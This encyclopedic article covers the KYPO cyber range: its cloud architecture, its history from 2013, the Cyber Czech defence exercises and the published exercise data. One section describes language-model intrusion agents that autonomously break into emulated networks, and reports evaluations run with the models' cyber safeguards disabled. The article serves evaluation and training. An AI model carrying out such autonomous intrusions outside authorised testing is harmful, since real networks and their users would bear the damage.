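# The KYPO cyber range platform from Masaryk University

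## What a cyber range is and where KYPO fits

KYPO is a cyber range, a closed computing environment that reproduces networks and systems so that people can safely practise or test attacks and defence. Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, started work on it in 2013. In 2020 it released the software as the open-source KYPO Cyber Range Platform (KYPO CRP), under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Active development has since ended. According to Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* page, the code and documentation remain public, and a successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform, is compatible with the older software.

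KYPO is short for "cybernetic polygon". In Czech, a *polygon* is a training ground for some technology, and the word is mostly military, according to Masaryk University's *10th anniversary of the KYPO Cyber Range Platform* (2023). The platform came out of CSIRT-MU, the university's computer security incident response team, which Tovarňák (2017), in *KYPO Cyber Range*, lists as the first certified team of its kind in the Czech Republic. CSIRT-MU began in 2009 as a few IT experts in a small office. As it grew, outside organisations kept asking it for help, and the team concluded that too few people knew how to respond to an attack.

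The Czech Ministry of the Interior funded KYPO as a research project in 2013. In 2015 the platform hosted the first Cyber Czech, a national defence exercise. The EU-funded research project CONCORDIA (2020) announced the platform's open-source release on 12 November 2020. KYPO CRP won its category in the European Commission's Innovation Radar competition in 2021. CONCORDIA ended in March 2023, and development has since moved to the CyberRangeCZ Platform. The university's anniversary page also calls the 2015 system KYPO CRP, which can mislead because that system was an earlier generation and ran on different cloud software from the 2020 release.

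### Definition and purpose

The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), a Brussels non-profit whose members include companies, research centres and public administrations, found that people used "cyber range" in two senses. Some meant the simulated network itself, and others meant the software that creates such networks and lets people work in them. ECSO's *Understanding Cyber Ranges* (2020) uses the second sense and defines a range as a platform for developing, delivering and using "interactive simulation environments". Each environment represents an organisation's computers, industrial equipment and applications, and can also include attacks, ordinary users and the outside internet services that the organisation relies on.

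The choice matters in practice because an imitation network designed for one purpose takes a lot of time and effort to change. A platform lets its users create many networks, and KYPO is a range in this sense.

The definition is broad, though, and ECSO concedes that a powerful laptop running a virtual environment could count as an extreme case. *The Current State of The Art and Future of European Cyber Range* (2021) adopts the same wording but describes the term as still needing clarification. Buyers can tell little about what a given range can do from the label alone, so they have to ask about individual features. ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2025) is a questionnaire for that purpose, with items that run from the underlying cloud software to whether an instructor can replay a session. Its annex lists five open-source platforms, including KYPO, which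 it describes as "very focused on education".

*KYPO* (Čeleda, Čegan and colleagues, 2015) opens with the point that operational systems are the wrong place to test attacks. An attack worth practising does damage when it succeeds. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, 2017) describes a scenario in which attackers scan a network, break into its public servers, move on to the internal machines and finally shut down a critical application. Trainees could not safely rehearse that last step on a working power grid. A Masaryk University press release on the opening of the KYPO laboratory gives the example of a nuclear power plant, which experts can model virtually without entering the real one. Practising defence on a live network is also risky, since a beginner who blocks the wrong traffic can take down a service as thoroughly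 as an attacker.

### Virtual machines and private clouds

Most ranges build their imitation networks from virtual machines, because using a physical computer for every machine would be slow to set up and expensive. A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a complete computer, with its own operating system, disk and network connections. Many of them share one physical server, where software called a hypervisor keeps them from interfering with one another and gives each a share of the memory and processing power.

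Containers are an alternative to virtual machines that uses fewer resources. A container packages an application with the files it needs but uses the core of the host's operating system (the kernel) instead of running its own. ECSO points to two drawbacks. Containers alone cannot reproduce a full Windows company network with Active Directory, the Microsoft system through which an organisation manages its users and their permissions. They are also less isolated than virtual machines, which have a boundary closer to the hardware, because a flaw in the shared kernel can expose neighbouring containers. The virtual machine boundary has flaws as well, though researchers publish them less often. Isolation is a serious consideration for a cyber range because participants are invited to carry out attacks there.

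A cloud is a group of servers under common management software, from which users or programs can request virtual machines and networks as needed. A company rents this capacity to anyone in a public cloud, such as Amazon Web Services, while an organisation runs a private cloud for itself or its clients. A private cloud costs more at the start, but the operator controls the data, which matters because records of an exercise can reveal how good a country's or a company's defenders are. Public providers also restrict attacks that could disrupt their other customers, such as floods of traffic that knock a service offline.

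KYPO CRP uses OpenStack, open-source software that turns a group of servers into a cloud. It does so because the range has to create virtual machines, networks and firewall rules on demand, and OpenStack offers several ways to automate all of these, according to *Cybersecurity platform*, documentation from the Czech research computing infrastructure e-INFRA CZ. An institution can install OpenStack on its own servers without licence fees, though the university acknowledged in 2023 that requiring it might put some companies off.

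### Emulation and simulation

Emulation means running real operating systems and software on virtual machines or in containers, while simulation means computing the effects of attack and defence in a model. In a simulator, "exploit the web server" may be a single action that succeeds with a fixed probability. In an emulated network, the attacker has to send traffic to a real web server, which may crash, time out or respond unexpectedly.

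The literature uses "simulation" and "emulation" loosely. ECSO's definition refers to "simulation environments" throughout, and the KYPO team's 2015 paper calls the exercise network "simulated" although it ran real operating systems. KYPO is an emulator in the stricter sense, since Masaryk University's *Use Cases* page describes it as providing virtual networks with full operating systems and network devices.

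Researchers still use simulators because they are fast. An agent that learns by trial and error may need an enormous number of attempts, and virtual machines take time to start and respond. For this reason, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained its defending agents in a simulator and only afterwards evaluated them on a virtualised network. Whether skills carry over from one to the other has to be tested. *NASimEmu* (2023) trained an attacking agent in simulation and then ran it on an emulated network of ten virtual hosts, all on one consumer-grade computer. The agent scanned and exploited machines and moved through them into parts of the network behind a firewall. Some of its actions failed because real connections are sometimes unreliable, which the simulator did not model. This was a qualitative test on a single small network,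 so it shows that transfer can happen but not how often.

Emulated networks also differ from real ones. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between training environment and reality into two parts, the imitation of the network and the modelling of the task. Imitating a network includes imitating its users. Office employees browse, send mail and log in at odd hours, and their traffic gives an intruder both cover and opportunities. A range can run every operating system faithfully and still have much less of this traffic than the network it imitates.

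### Infrastructure described as code

An administrator can create and connect machines in a cloud and install their software by hand, keeping notes. With infrastructure as code, the administrator instead describes the machines, networks and settings in text files, and a program builds what they describe. Anyone with the files and a suitable cloud can then rebuild the network, and others can inspect changes to it because they are made in the files.

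After six runs of Cyber Czech, Vykopal and colleagues advised organisers to describe their machines with an automation tool such as Ansible, because a wiki page or readme file "becomes outdated very soon". The university later named its approach "everything as code". Authors write both the training scenario and the infrastructure in a format that people can read and software can check, with as little manual work as possible at deployment.

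The files produce a sandbox, which Čeleda and colleagues defined in 2015 as an isolated set of virtual machines and networks together with its monitoring configuration. They already listed repeatable experiments as one of its benefits. The files don't fully guarantee repeatability, because if a file specifies the newest version of a program, two builds a month apart may differ even though the file has not changed.

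### The teams of an exercise

Large exercises divide the participants by colour, and KYPO's organisers follow the common scheme:

- The Red team plays the attackers.
- The Blue teams are the learners. They take over a compromised network, secure it and deal with Red's attacks.
- The White team manages and referees. It also plays the outside world, for instance by sending the Blue teams questions from invented journalists.
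- The Green team looks after the range itself: it configures the machines and the scoring system, and repairs whatever breaks.

In the Cyber Czech format, the Red team follows a predefined attack scenario and exploits only the weaknesses that the organisers left in the network, so that every Blue team faces an equal load. With the attack more or less fixed, the teams differ in how well they defend.

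The Green team of an exercise consists of the technicians, but in research on automated defence a "green agent" is a program that imitates ordinary users.

### AI intrusion agents and repeated trials

An AI intrusion agent plans and carries out a network break-in by itself. Typically, a language model receives an objective and a set of attack tools. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, repeating this until it reaches the objective or uses up its budget. It isn't given a script like the Red team's, because its choice of route is a large part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

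The best of these agents are now very capable. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, which has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are not a measure of what a member of the public would get from them.

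Results are often more mixed than this, and then the number of runs matters a lot. In earlier tests by AISI, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If 60% and 30% were the models' exact success rates, an evaluator who ran each model once would see only the better one succeed 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), a tie 46% of the time, and only the weaker one succeed 12% of the time.

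Ten trials each are a modest improvement. The standard error of a measured success rate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate and n the number of trials. For p = 0.6 and ten trials it is about 15 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes roughly a hundred trials. If both models really succeeded 45% of the time, their scores would still differ by three or more successes out of ten in about one comparison in four. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because an agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve trials of a series about once in twenty series.

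Evaluators can also use their runs to test agents on many networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,148 range instances, made from 287 attack chains in four network contexts each, with one run for every combination of model, range and condition. This gives a good average across networks but doesn't show how much one agent's results vary on the same network, which evaluators need to know to judge whether a single success was luck.

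The arithmetic above also assumes that every trial is a separate attempt at the same task. But an intruder changes the network it enters, perhaps by creating accounts, leaving tools on a server or crashing a service that was the only route to the next machine. A second agent that started in the altered network would face an easier task or an impossible one, so its result would be a poor measure of its skill. Evaluators therefore need to return the network to a known state before each trial. *KYPO Cyber Range* describes this ability in the US military's National Cyber Range, whose operators can restore a saved baseline and repeat a test with different variables. With infrastructure as code, an evaluator can discard the used sandbox and build a fresh one from the same files. Of KYPO's original uses, the training tutorial is closer to this than the big exercise because, as Čeleda and colleagues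 remarked in 2015, a tutorial can run many times, whereas an exercise is a one-off event.

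## The first platform, 2013 to 2015

Masaryk University built KYPO to address a shortage of trained people and to support research. Its IT experts had started their first network security project in 2007, according to the university's Magazín M, and the security team tested its intrusion detection methods on the large campus network. Tovarňák wrote in 2017 that the team could safely test little else there and couldn't repeat an experiment under the same conditions. Existing cyber ranges didn't fully suit the team either, and some were open only to military users.

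### The grant and the laboratory

University accounts disagree about whom the team approached with the idea, and when. Masaryk University's 2023 anniversary history names NÚKIB, the national cyber security agency, and dates the approach to 2013. It can't have been NÚKIB, which was only created in 2017. Another university history, *Story*, dates the approach to 2011–2012 and names the "National Security Agency, which dealt with cybersecurity at that time". This was almost certainly the National Security Authority (NBÚ), which also took part in the first exercise in 2015. The earlier date is also more plausible, because the team had to win a public tender before its funding began in April 2013.

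The Czech Ministry of the Interior funded the work as project VG20132015103, which ran from 1 April 2013 to 30 September 2015. According to *Cybernetic Proving Ground*, the public record kept by the Czech technology agency TA ČR, the subsidy was 10.455 million crowns, a thousand crowns less than the approved cost. The project aimed to create an environment for developing new ways to protect critical infrastructure, such as power networks, by running and analysing complex attacks on virtual copies of it. The ministry's booklet on projects it had supported, *Příklady podpořených projektů v Programu bezpečnostního výzkumu České republiky v letech 2010–2015*, lists KYPO under the threat of terrorism. The ministry gave the finished project its top grade, "excellent".

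The laboratory opened in May 2015. KYPO got a large hall in the university's new Faculty of Informatics building after plans to put a helicopter simulator there were dropped. The training area has six movable tables with built-in touch computers, and each table seats three or four people. A control centre and a visitors' gallery are above the training area. According to *Masaryk University opens a training place for cyber-attacks* (Fojtů, 2015), the university expected students, companies, the NBÚ and other security forces to use the laboratory.

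Fojtů reported a cost of 22 million crowns, paid by the state's security research programme and a programme for enterprise and innovation. The sum covers the facility and "related infrastructure", so it is a poor estimate of the software's cost. If the security research share was the 2013 grant, the enterprise and innovation programme must have paid at least 11.5 million crowns.

### What the older testbeds lacked

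*Cloud-based Testbed for Simulation of Cyber Attacks* (Kouřil, Rebok and colleagues, 2014) is the earliest full description of the design. It still calls the platform the Cybernetic Proving Ground and compares it with two groups of older systems.

The first group used Emulab, a network research testbed in development since 2000. An Emulab user writes a detailed description of a network, and the software sets it up on a dedicated cluster of computers. DETER, an American security testbed begun in 2004, and TWISC in Taiwan both relied on Emulab's software. Kouřil and colleagues objected that Emulab supported only IPv4, the older version of internet addressing, and restricted which hardware and operating systems an institution could use to build the testbed.

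The second group ran on virtual machines but needed dedicated servers. ViSe, LVC and V-NetLab used the commercial VMware software, and another testbed used KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Owning the servers gives a team full control, which makes features easier to add. But the initial cost is high, and the testbed can grow only when the team buys more machines.

These are fair reasons for building something new, but they don't show that KYPO was the better testbed overall. In their design paper for the 2017 ICSOFT software conference, Vykopal and colleagues credited Emulab with accurate, repeatable results under moderate network load. DETER had hundreds of computers, its own tools for generating traffic and managing experiments, and a way to run risky experiments under tight control. Its users reached machines through a single gateway by SSH, a text-based remote login, whereas KYPO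 offered whole desktops in a web browser. The US National Cyber Range could imitate up to 40,000 nodes, while KYPO's 2014 pilot could hold several local networks of about a dozen machines each. Nobody ran the same experiment on KYPO and a rival, so the comparison covers features and access but not measured speed or realism.

### Requirements and the cloud layer

The developers and stakeholders ranked a long list of requirements from "must have" to "would like, but will not have". Čeleda and colleagues set out eight main ones for a NATO symposium in October 2015, and the 2017 paper has nearly the same list. KYPO had to be flexible, scalable, cheap to run, easy to use and able to monitor itself. It had to isolate sandboxes while allowing outside connections. The team also wanted to offer it as a service and publish it as open source.

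The designers chose an existing cloud because of scale and cost. CERIT-SC, the university's scientific computing centre, supplied the machines and, according to CERIT-SC's *Cybernetic providing ground*, also helped to develop the testbed. KYPO could take more capacity when an exercise needed it and release it afterwards. This kept the project's own costs low, though those costs did not include the servers, which had already been paid for by someone else.

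The first generation of KYPO ran on OpenNebula, an open-source package for managing clouds, rather than on OpenStack. Kouřil and colleagues built their prototype with OpenNebula's command-line tools, and in 2015 CERIT-SC was managing the OpenNebula installation the platform used. To avoid depending on OpenNebula, the designers put a driver between the cloud and the rest of the platform. The upper layers sent the driver general requests for machines or networks, and the driver translated them into OpenNebula commands, so in principle supporting a different cloud required only a new driver.

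KYPO was still running on OpenNebula in 2017. Vykopal and colleagues wrote that year that it could run on either OpenNebula or OpenStack, but also that the adaptation to OpenStack was "under development". The open-source release of November 2020 used OpenStack, so the switch happened between those dates. It probably came with the third generation of the platform, which was in development from 2018 according to *Scalable Learning Environments for Teaching Cybersecurity Hands-on* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2021).

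### Sandboxes and virtual networks

The platform built sandboxes from a scenario file. *KYPO: A Tool for Collaborative Study of Cyberattacks in Safe Cloud Environment* (Eichler, Ošlejšek and Toth, 2015) describes this as a structured text file containing the network's layout, the properties of its links, and the participants' roles and goals. The platform could use one file to create a single sandbox or many identical ones. Each sandbox had a management node, an extra virtual machine that controlled the environment and stored the measurements.

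Čeleda and colleagues mention that the developers sometimes edited particular virtual machines through OpenNebula's graphical interface instead of through the file. A second sandbox built from the same file might lack those changes.

The network was the hardest part to make flexible. Kouřil and colleagues wanted users to control layer 3, the level at which computers have internet addresses and routers choose paths. A sandbox could then contain any addresses, including public ones assigned to someone on the real internet. Ordinary clouds didn't allow this, so the team made the network equipment out of virtual machines as well.

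Each local network had a LAN management node, a virtual machine running the software network switch Open vSwitch. The cloud connected every host to its own port on this node through a separate virtual LAN (VLAN), which uses numbered tags to keep its traffic apart from other traffic on the same cables. Each VLAN had only two ends, so it behaved like a private cable. The node forwarded traffic without using IP addresses, so users could choose their own. A routing node connected the local networks. The LAN management node could slow or cut a link, or drop packets, to imitate a mobile phone or home broadband connection.

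The drawback is that every virtual cable needs a unique tag within the infrastructure. A VLAN tag has 12 bits, which leaves 4,094 usable numbers. The network that Čeleda and colleagues prepared for the first exercise had about 110 hosts and would need at least 110 tags under this scheme, so 37 networks of that size would nearly exhaust the supply. By 2017, KYPO was using Q-in-Q, which puts two tags on each piece of traffic and allows more than 16 million combinations.

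Tovarňák also pointed out that this method required all the machines of one local network to be on the same physical server, whereas a cloud's scheduler normally places each machine wherever there is room. An alternative, VXLAN, wraps the traffic in ordinary internet packets, which can travel between servers. But the physical network then has to carry packets of at least 1,554 bytes, and the usual Ethernet limit is 1,500. Cloud security rules, though sensible in a shared cloud, also made it harder to rehearse attacks because they barred ordinary virtual machines from acting as routers or sending traffic under a false address.

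The platform's need for isolation conflicted with its need for interoperability. To isolate the controls, the designers sent control commands and measurements over a management network that the users' machines had no connection to. An attack that spread through every interface it could find would still not reach the controls. But some research requires access to outside systems, for example to study how an infected computer communicates with the criminals' real server, so the designers provided filtered connections through a firewall. By 2017 they had also built "KYPO points" for equipment that can't run as a virtual machine. A KYPO point is a small Raspberry Pi computer that, once switched on, connects the equipment to a sandbox through an encrypted tunnel.

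### Monitoring

All traffic in a local network passed through its LAN management node, so the platform monitored it there. The node's virtual switch copied the traffic to a probe, which could save complete packets or produce flow records. Flow records summarize who communicated with whom, for how long, and how much data they exchanged. The probe sent its measurements over the management network, so they didn't mix with the experiment's traffic.

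The built-in monitoring covered less than Čeleda and colleagues had required. They had wanted the platform itself to collect data from inside the machines, including logs. Their October 2015 slides describe only the network monitoring as built in, and for the first exercise the team added log collection and checks on running services "ad hoc". The 2014 prototype could already measure a machine's processor load, memory use and open connections, but these measurements give much less information than a record of what somebody did on it.

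Vykopal and colleagues explained in 2017 that detailed monitoring is difficult because it needs software on the machines that participants use, and participants may disable it, accidentally or deliberately. Organisers who need the data for scoring have to forbid participants to touch the software, which reminds everyone that the network is artificial. They can instead make the software part of the scenario and let participants treat it as they would in real life, but then they may lose the data. The same choice arises with any intruder who gains full control of a machine.

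### The web portal

To make access easy, the team designed the platform so that participants needed only a web browser, with no plugins. They built the portal on Liferay, a system that assembles web pages from separate windows. One window showed a map of the network, and clicking on a computer opened its desktop. Others showed graphs of the measurements or let the user go back to an earlier moment. Experts could use SSH instead of the portal.

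By 2017 the portal had roles based on the skill each job required. A scenarist designed the scenario and its web pages, and an organiser allocated sandboxes and invited people. Ordinary participants saw only the machines for their part, while supervisors could open all of them. Participants could work in private sandboxes, examine the same data separately in a shared one, or join teams of attackers and defenders.

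Browser access also suited the plan to offer KYPO as a service. Čeleda and colleagues argued that a typical security team couldn't afford to develop and maintain such a platform, so Masaryk University would run it and others would log in.

### First experiments and trials

Kouřil and colleagues tested the prototype with an attack that makes a web server unavailable by opening many connections and never finishing the requests. They ran the attack twice, for ten minutes each time, once with a server module that closes connections that take too long and once without it. The attacking machine was set to open 500 connections at a rate of 20 per second. In both runs the server stopped responding after 14 seconds, when the attacker could have opened about 280. With the module, the server was available again in 60 seconds. Without it, the server stayed down for the remaining 586 seconds.

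Processor and memory use showed no unusual peaks on any machine, but the attack was visible in the number of open connections. The team ran each condition only once, which gives little indication of how much the timings would vary. Still, it had changed one component while keeping the rest of the network the same, which it could not do on the campus network.

*Cloud-based Security Research Testbed* (Jirsík, Husák and colleagues, 2014) describes a second demonstration, which reproduced a flood attack on Czech websites from March 2013, the month before KYPO's grant began. The real attacks had hit news sites, banks and mobile operators over four days. The reproduction lasted nine minutes on a much smaller network, and the platform issued the commands at set times. Two machines attacked first, more joined in two steps, and the attack stopped after six minutes and forty seconds. A fixed timetable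 makes an experiment easy to repeat, but the attacker can't react to the defender.

The first outside users came to a conference tutorial in 2014, where 20 participants each had a private sandbox and tried to break into a company server. Another 25 people played the game at a meeting of incident response teams in 2015. Eichler, Ošlejšek and Toth saw no significant problems at these events but collected no formal feedback, so they arranged a separate evaluation with ten students from the university. All ten rated their knowledge of hacking and flood attacks higher afterwards. This is weak evidence that people learned more on KYPO than they would have in an ordinary class, because the evaluation had few students, no comparison group and no test of their skills.

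## The Cyber Czech national exercises, from 2015

On 6 and 7 October 2015, the National Security Authority (NBÚ) and Masaryk University ran Cyber Czech, the country's first national technical exercise in cyber defence, in the new KYPO laboratory in Brno. Twenty officials from key ministries and other state bodies formed five teams of four and spent six hours defending a simulated network of a large power plant. The attackers came from the NBÚ's National Cyber Security Centre and the KYPO team. They started with simple floods of traffic and progressed to an attack on the systems of an important industrial company, according to Masaryk University's press release *Úřady cvičily boj proti kybernetickým útokům* (2015).

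The scenario applied the Czech cyber security act of 2014, so the teams also had to assess the legal consequences of incidents and how the media might react. Martina Ulmanová of the NBÚ said the aim was to show how destructive a series of attacks could be, not to find a winner. Michal Bulant, a vice-rector of the university, called the exercise the first stress test of the whole KYPO facility.

About 40 people took part, with roughly one organiser for every defender. Students did some of the preparation. In the master's thesis *Bezpečnostní cvičení v KYPO*, Kostelník looked at other security exercises for ideas and described how to build several of the virtual machines. The format was inspired by Locked Shields, an exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

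### The 2016 exercise and later runs

On 18 and 19 October 2016, 24 experts from the state, companies and security forces defended a system that managed the railway network, including a shipment of nuclear waste. In the scenario, tensions over the migration crisis had led to violence and hacking, neighbouring countries were reporting attacks on their railways, and a train collision had killed many people. The organisers had increased the number of teams to six and added devices and services, according to Masaryk University's *Experti cvičili obranu železniční sítě před hackery* (2016). They also brought in real journalists, whose questions the teams had to answer during the attacks. Masaryk University's magazine reported that guests from Finland, Estonia and other countries came to watch.

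Each annual edition could have several runs with different participants. Vykopal and colleagues counted six runs between 2015 and 2017, with about 120 learners in total. Masaryk University's *Third round of cyber exercise Cyber Czech is taking place* announced a 2016 run for participants from southern Europe. Teams from Estonia, Israel, Croatia and South Korea came for the second exercise of 2018, on 20 and 21 November, according to Masaryk University's *Cvičení Cyber Czech 2018 s účastí zahraničních týmů* (2019). Participants from six western Balkan countries had also visited by September 2019. That month, Tomáš Plesník, the head of the university's security team, told Fojtů (2019) in *Kyberbezpečnostní tým MUNI slaví 10 let. Ukáže, co dovede* that many countries had no comparable technology, so their experts had to travel.

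The last confirmed run took place on 19 and 20 March 2019, with 20 learners from Czech public administration and critical infrastructure. By then NÚKIB had replaced the NBÚ as the university's partner. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* (Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal, 2020) states that the run used the "KYPO Cyber Range Platform". Like the 2015 system, this was probably an earlier generation than the open-source platform, because the run took place twenty months before the open-source release and the paper refers readers to the 2017 design paper for details of the range.

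The series seems to have ended after that, or at least to have stopped running on KYPO. In an undated description from 2019 or later, NÚKIB wrote that "until now" it had developed Cyber Czech with the university and run it on KYPO. Masaryk University later referred to the exercises in the past tense, as experience that KYPO CRP was built on. The exercise chapter of NÚKIB's *Zpráva o stavu kybernetické bezpečnosti České republiky 2025* lists Locked Shields, another NATO exercise called Cyber Coalition, and an exercise in helping allies remotely, but not Cyber Czech.

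This isn't proof, because NÚKIB organised 11 exercises in 2025 and named only a few. In a bachelor's thesis from 2023 or later, Weissbergerova still calls Cyber Czech the only regular exercise in the country, but bases the description on an undated university page and names no recent run. There is no sign that the series moved to another platform. The university continued to run exercises for other clients. Masaryk University's *Resilient and Ready* (2023) describes one on KYPO CRP for the electricity producer ČEZ.

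### Preparing an exercise

By 2017 the standard format had 24 learners in six Blue teams. The 25 organisers formed a Red team of 12, a White team of 8 and a Green team of 5. Vykopal and colleagues divided the organisers' work into preparation, a dry run, execution, evaluation and repetition.

Preparation took several months and most of the effort. The organisers first set the learning objectives, then wrote the background story and planned the tasks for the Red and White teams. They could start building the network from an outline of this scenario, but the scoring needed a more detailed version, with a value for every attack, service and task. Čeleda and colleagues explained in 2015 that most of the building work went into the Blue teams' machines, because each needed specific weaknesses for the attackers to exploit. Their first design gave each Blue team public-facing servers, desktops and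 internal servers. By 2017 the network also had a segment for industrial control systems.

Meanwhile, the White team invited the learners and had them assess their own skills. It used the answers to spread experts evenly across the teams and give each team a mix of specialities. Vykopal and colleagues recommended asking concrete questions, such as which tools a person uses to detect attacks, rather than general ones about experience. But they found self-assessment inaccurate and planned to replace it with short quizzes and practical tests.

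Once the Green team had deployed the network, the Red and White teams spent a full day testing the attacks and tasks on it without any Blue teams. This was the last chance to change the scenario before the dry run.

The dry run was a complete rehearsal with volunteer Blue teams on the final timetable, and it required almost as many people as the real event. It also showed whether the Green team could rebuild the network reliably. Poor documentation made this harder, since a small change to a complicated scenario could have effects that nobody had written down. Vykopal and colleagues warned against fitting the scoring too closely to the dry run. If the volunteers are more skilled than the learners, or their teams are larger, the resulting scoring may not suit the learners.

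### Running it

The learners played emergency security teams taking over a network they had never seen, so the organisers gave them a map, passwords and a background story. The story explained who their users were, which news sites mattered and which security team they reported to.

They then had a familiarisation period, in which the Red team did nothing and the Blue teams could look for and repair weaknesses. In 2017 this lasted several hours, and in March 2019 it took up the whole first day. Vykopal and colleagues kept it short to put the learners under pressure. As a result, learners made mistakes, some of which broke their own systems before any attack had begun. The Green team could see these problems in its monitoring, and the White team gave hints.

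In 2019, the attacks came on the second day of the exercise and lasted six hours without a break. The table below condenses the 16-entry timetable published by Tovarňák and colleagues.

| Time from start | Planned attacks | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–1:00 | Scanning, then denial of service | Public-facing servers |
| 1:00–2:00 | Web attacks and phishing | Public-facing servers |
| 2:00–3:00 | More web attacks, ransomware, denial of service | Public-facing servers, users' computers |
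| 3:00–4:00 | Data theft, sabotage of a mission-critical application | Public-facing servers, users' computers, internal servers |
| 4:30–5:30 | Further sabotage, denial of service | Internal servers, public-facing servers |
| 5:30–6:00 | Sabotage of critical and non-critical systems | All parts of the network |

The Red team mostly used well-known attacks, and added its own malware to imitate a more sophisticated opponent. If a Blue team discovered an attacker's internet address early in the day, a single firewall rule blocking it might have ended the exercise for that team. The organisers therefore reserved 28 ranges of public addresses, and the attackers could switch among them at any time.

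Meanwhile, staff from NÚKIB and the university played the organisation's employees. They did routine work on the network and asked the Blue teams for help when something broke. A team that disconnected everything to keep the attackers out would lose points, because these users couldn't reach their services.

Straight after the attacks, the Red, White and Green teams gave a brief assessment. The full evaluation took weeks. The White team read the e-mails to judge how well each Blue team had reported incidents, shared information and dealt with legal questions, and the Red team analysed which attacks had worked against which teams. The results went into a workshop for the learners that lasted about half a day.

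Repeating an exercise with new learners took much less work because the network and scenario already existed. After one or two repetitions, the organisers could also skip the dry run. Vykopal and colleagues did not report working hours for first or repeat runs, so the amount of work saved is unknown.

### Scoring and equal conditions

Scoring was partly automatic and partly manual. In 2015, the monitoring program Nagios regularly checked whether the required services were running, and teams earned more points the longer their services stayed up. By 2017, the system was deducting points for services that were down.

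Members of the Red team entered the results of attacks by hand. The Blue team lost a fixed number of points for a successful attack and some of those points for a partial success. Deciding what counted as partial required expert judgement. The White team scored the reports and the answers to journalists. Slides by Čeleda and colleagues also list a penalty for ten minutes of direct access to a machine, which simulated a physical visit to the server room. A team that had locked itself out could use this access to get back in.

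During the exercise, everyone could see the total scores on a shared scoreboard. The organisers believed this added stress and competition. They didn't show the learners a breakdown, since that could have revealed attacks the learners were supposed to detect themselves.

To make the scores comparable, the organisers gave every Blue team the same starting network. For the March 2019 run, they built six networks with the same machines and internal addresses, one more than the five teams needed. Two machines with the same address normally can't communicate reliably with a third, so a central gateway translated each team's addresses into a separate range whenever traffic left its network. Each team saw only its own network and what looked like the internet, and could not reach the other teams' networks.

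A separate management network gave the support team access to almost every machine, even after attacks and hasty repairs had made the exercise network unreliable. When a Blue team reported a fault, the support team first looked for the cause. It repaired faults in the range itself, but gave only a hint if a Red attack or the Blue team's own mistake had caused the problem. The White team had to give every team the same amount of guidance.

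These measures made the starting conditions nearly identical, but the following six hours could vary between teams because human attackers had to respond to whatever each team had changed, and human referees decided how many points a partly successful attack was worth. The rules also seem to have loosened. In 2017 the Red team was supposed to keep to the scenario, whereas in 2019 the organisers encouraged its members to be creative. A gap of a few points between two teams could therefore come from the attackers or the referees as well as from the defenders' skill. This mattered little in an exercise meant for learning, but it would be a problem for anyone using the scores to measure ability.

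### What the organisers could automate

The exercise's fixed timetable seems well suited to automation, and Vykopal and colleagues thought that the Red and White teams could benefit from scripts for the planned attacks and tasks. But a script can fail for trivial reasons. For example, a Blue team may have moved a file that the script needs, and then a person has to step in. This problem comes from having active defenders, since the file would stay in its usual place on an undefended network built from the same files every time.

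Imitating ordinary users was even harder. In 2017, the team knew of no traffic generator that behaved like typical internet users and was easy to install in the exercise network. In 2019, people still played the role of employees.

People also had to interpret the monitoring results. If a service stopped during familiarisation, someone had probably made a mistake, and the organisers could help. Once the attacks had started, a Blue team might have shut down the same service for good reason. The Green team needed its own access to all machines to tell a fault in the range from an attack or a defender's decision. The rules specified that no attack would come from the Green team's account, so that the Blue teams could trust it.

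The organisers also found that participants learned a good deal after the exercise, especially novices and those who had found it difficult. During the exercise, participants saw that something had stopped working but often could not tell why. The workshop was their only chance to hear from the attackers what had happened. Vykopal and colleagues therefore advised organisers to take the workshop seriously and to hand out practical advice on securing systems.

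All of these lessons rest on the organisers' experience over six runs. The organisers surveyed the Blue teams but didn't publish the results in the 2017 paper, and they didn't test the learners' skills before and after. The evidence of what participants thought is mostly second-hand. After the 2016 exercise, Radim Ošťádal of the National Cyber Security Centre said that all the teams had kept defending to the end, and that the players especially valued facing real attacks in a practice environment and talking to real journalists. Masaryk University published these comments as first impressions the day after the exercise. They suggest that participants enjoyed the event and found it useful, but they don't show that it made them better defenders.

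### The data from March 2019

Tovarňák and colleagues recorded the March 2019 run and published the data in April 2020, with the consent of all 20 learners. They believed it was the first public dataset to combine network traffic and system logs from a complex defence exercise. The download, *Traffic and Log Data Captured During a Cyber Defense Exercise* (2020), is only 274.5 MB in compressed form, but it contains about 9.5 million records from 14.5 hours over the two days:

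- 469,113 records of network flows, with some details of the web, e-mail and other protocols involved
- 6,083,409 log entries from Linux machines
- 2,901,154 log entries from Windows machines

The Linux logs cover events such as remote logins and changes to user accounts. The Windows logs include logins, logouts and users gaining higher privileges. The organisers synchronised the machines' clocks, so a researcher can match a network connection with what happened on a machine at that moment. The download also includes a map of the network and the Red team's timetable. Because every name and document in the exercise was invented, Tovarňák and colleagues didn't have to anonymise anything, a step that often damages security data.

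*Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (2025), a dataset from a rehearsal for the NATO exercise, covers 31.6 hours and has 20 million flows, about 43 times as many as the Czech dataset.

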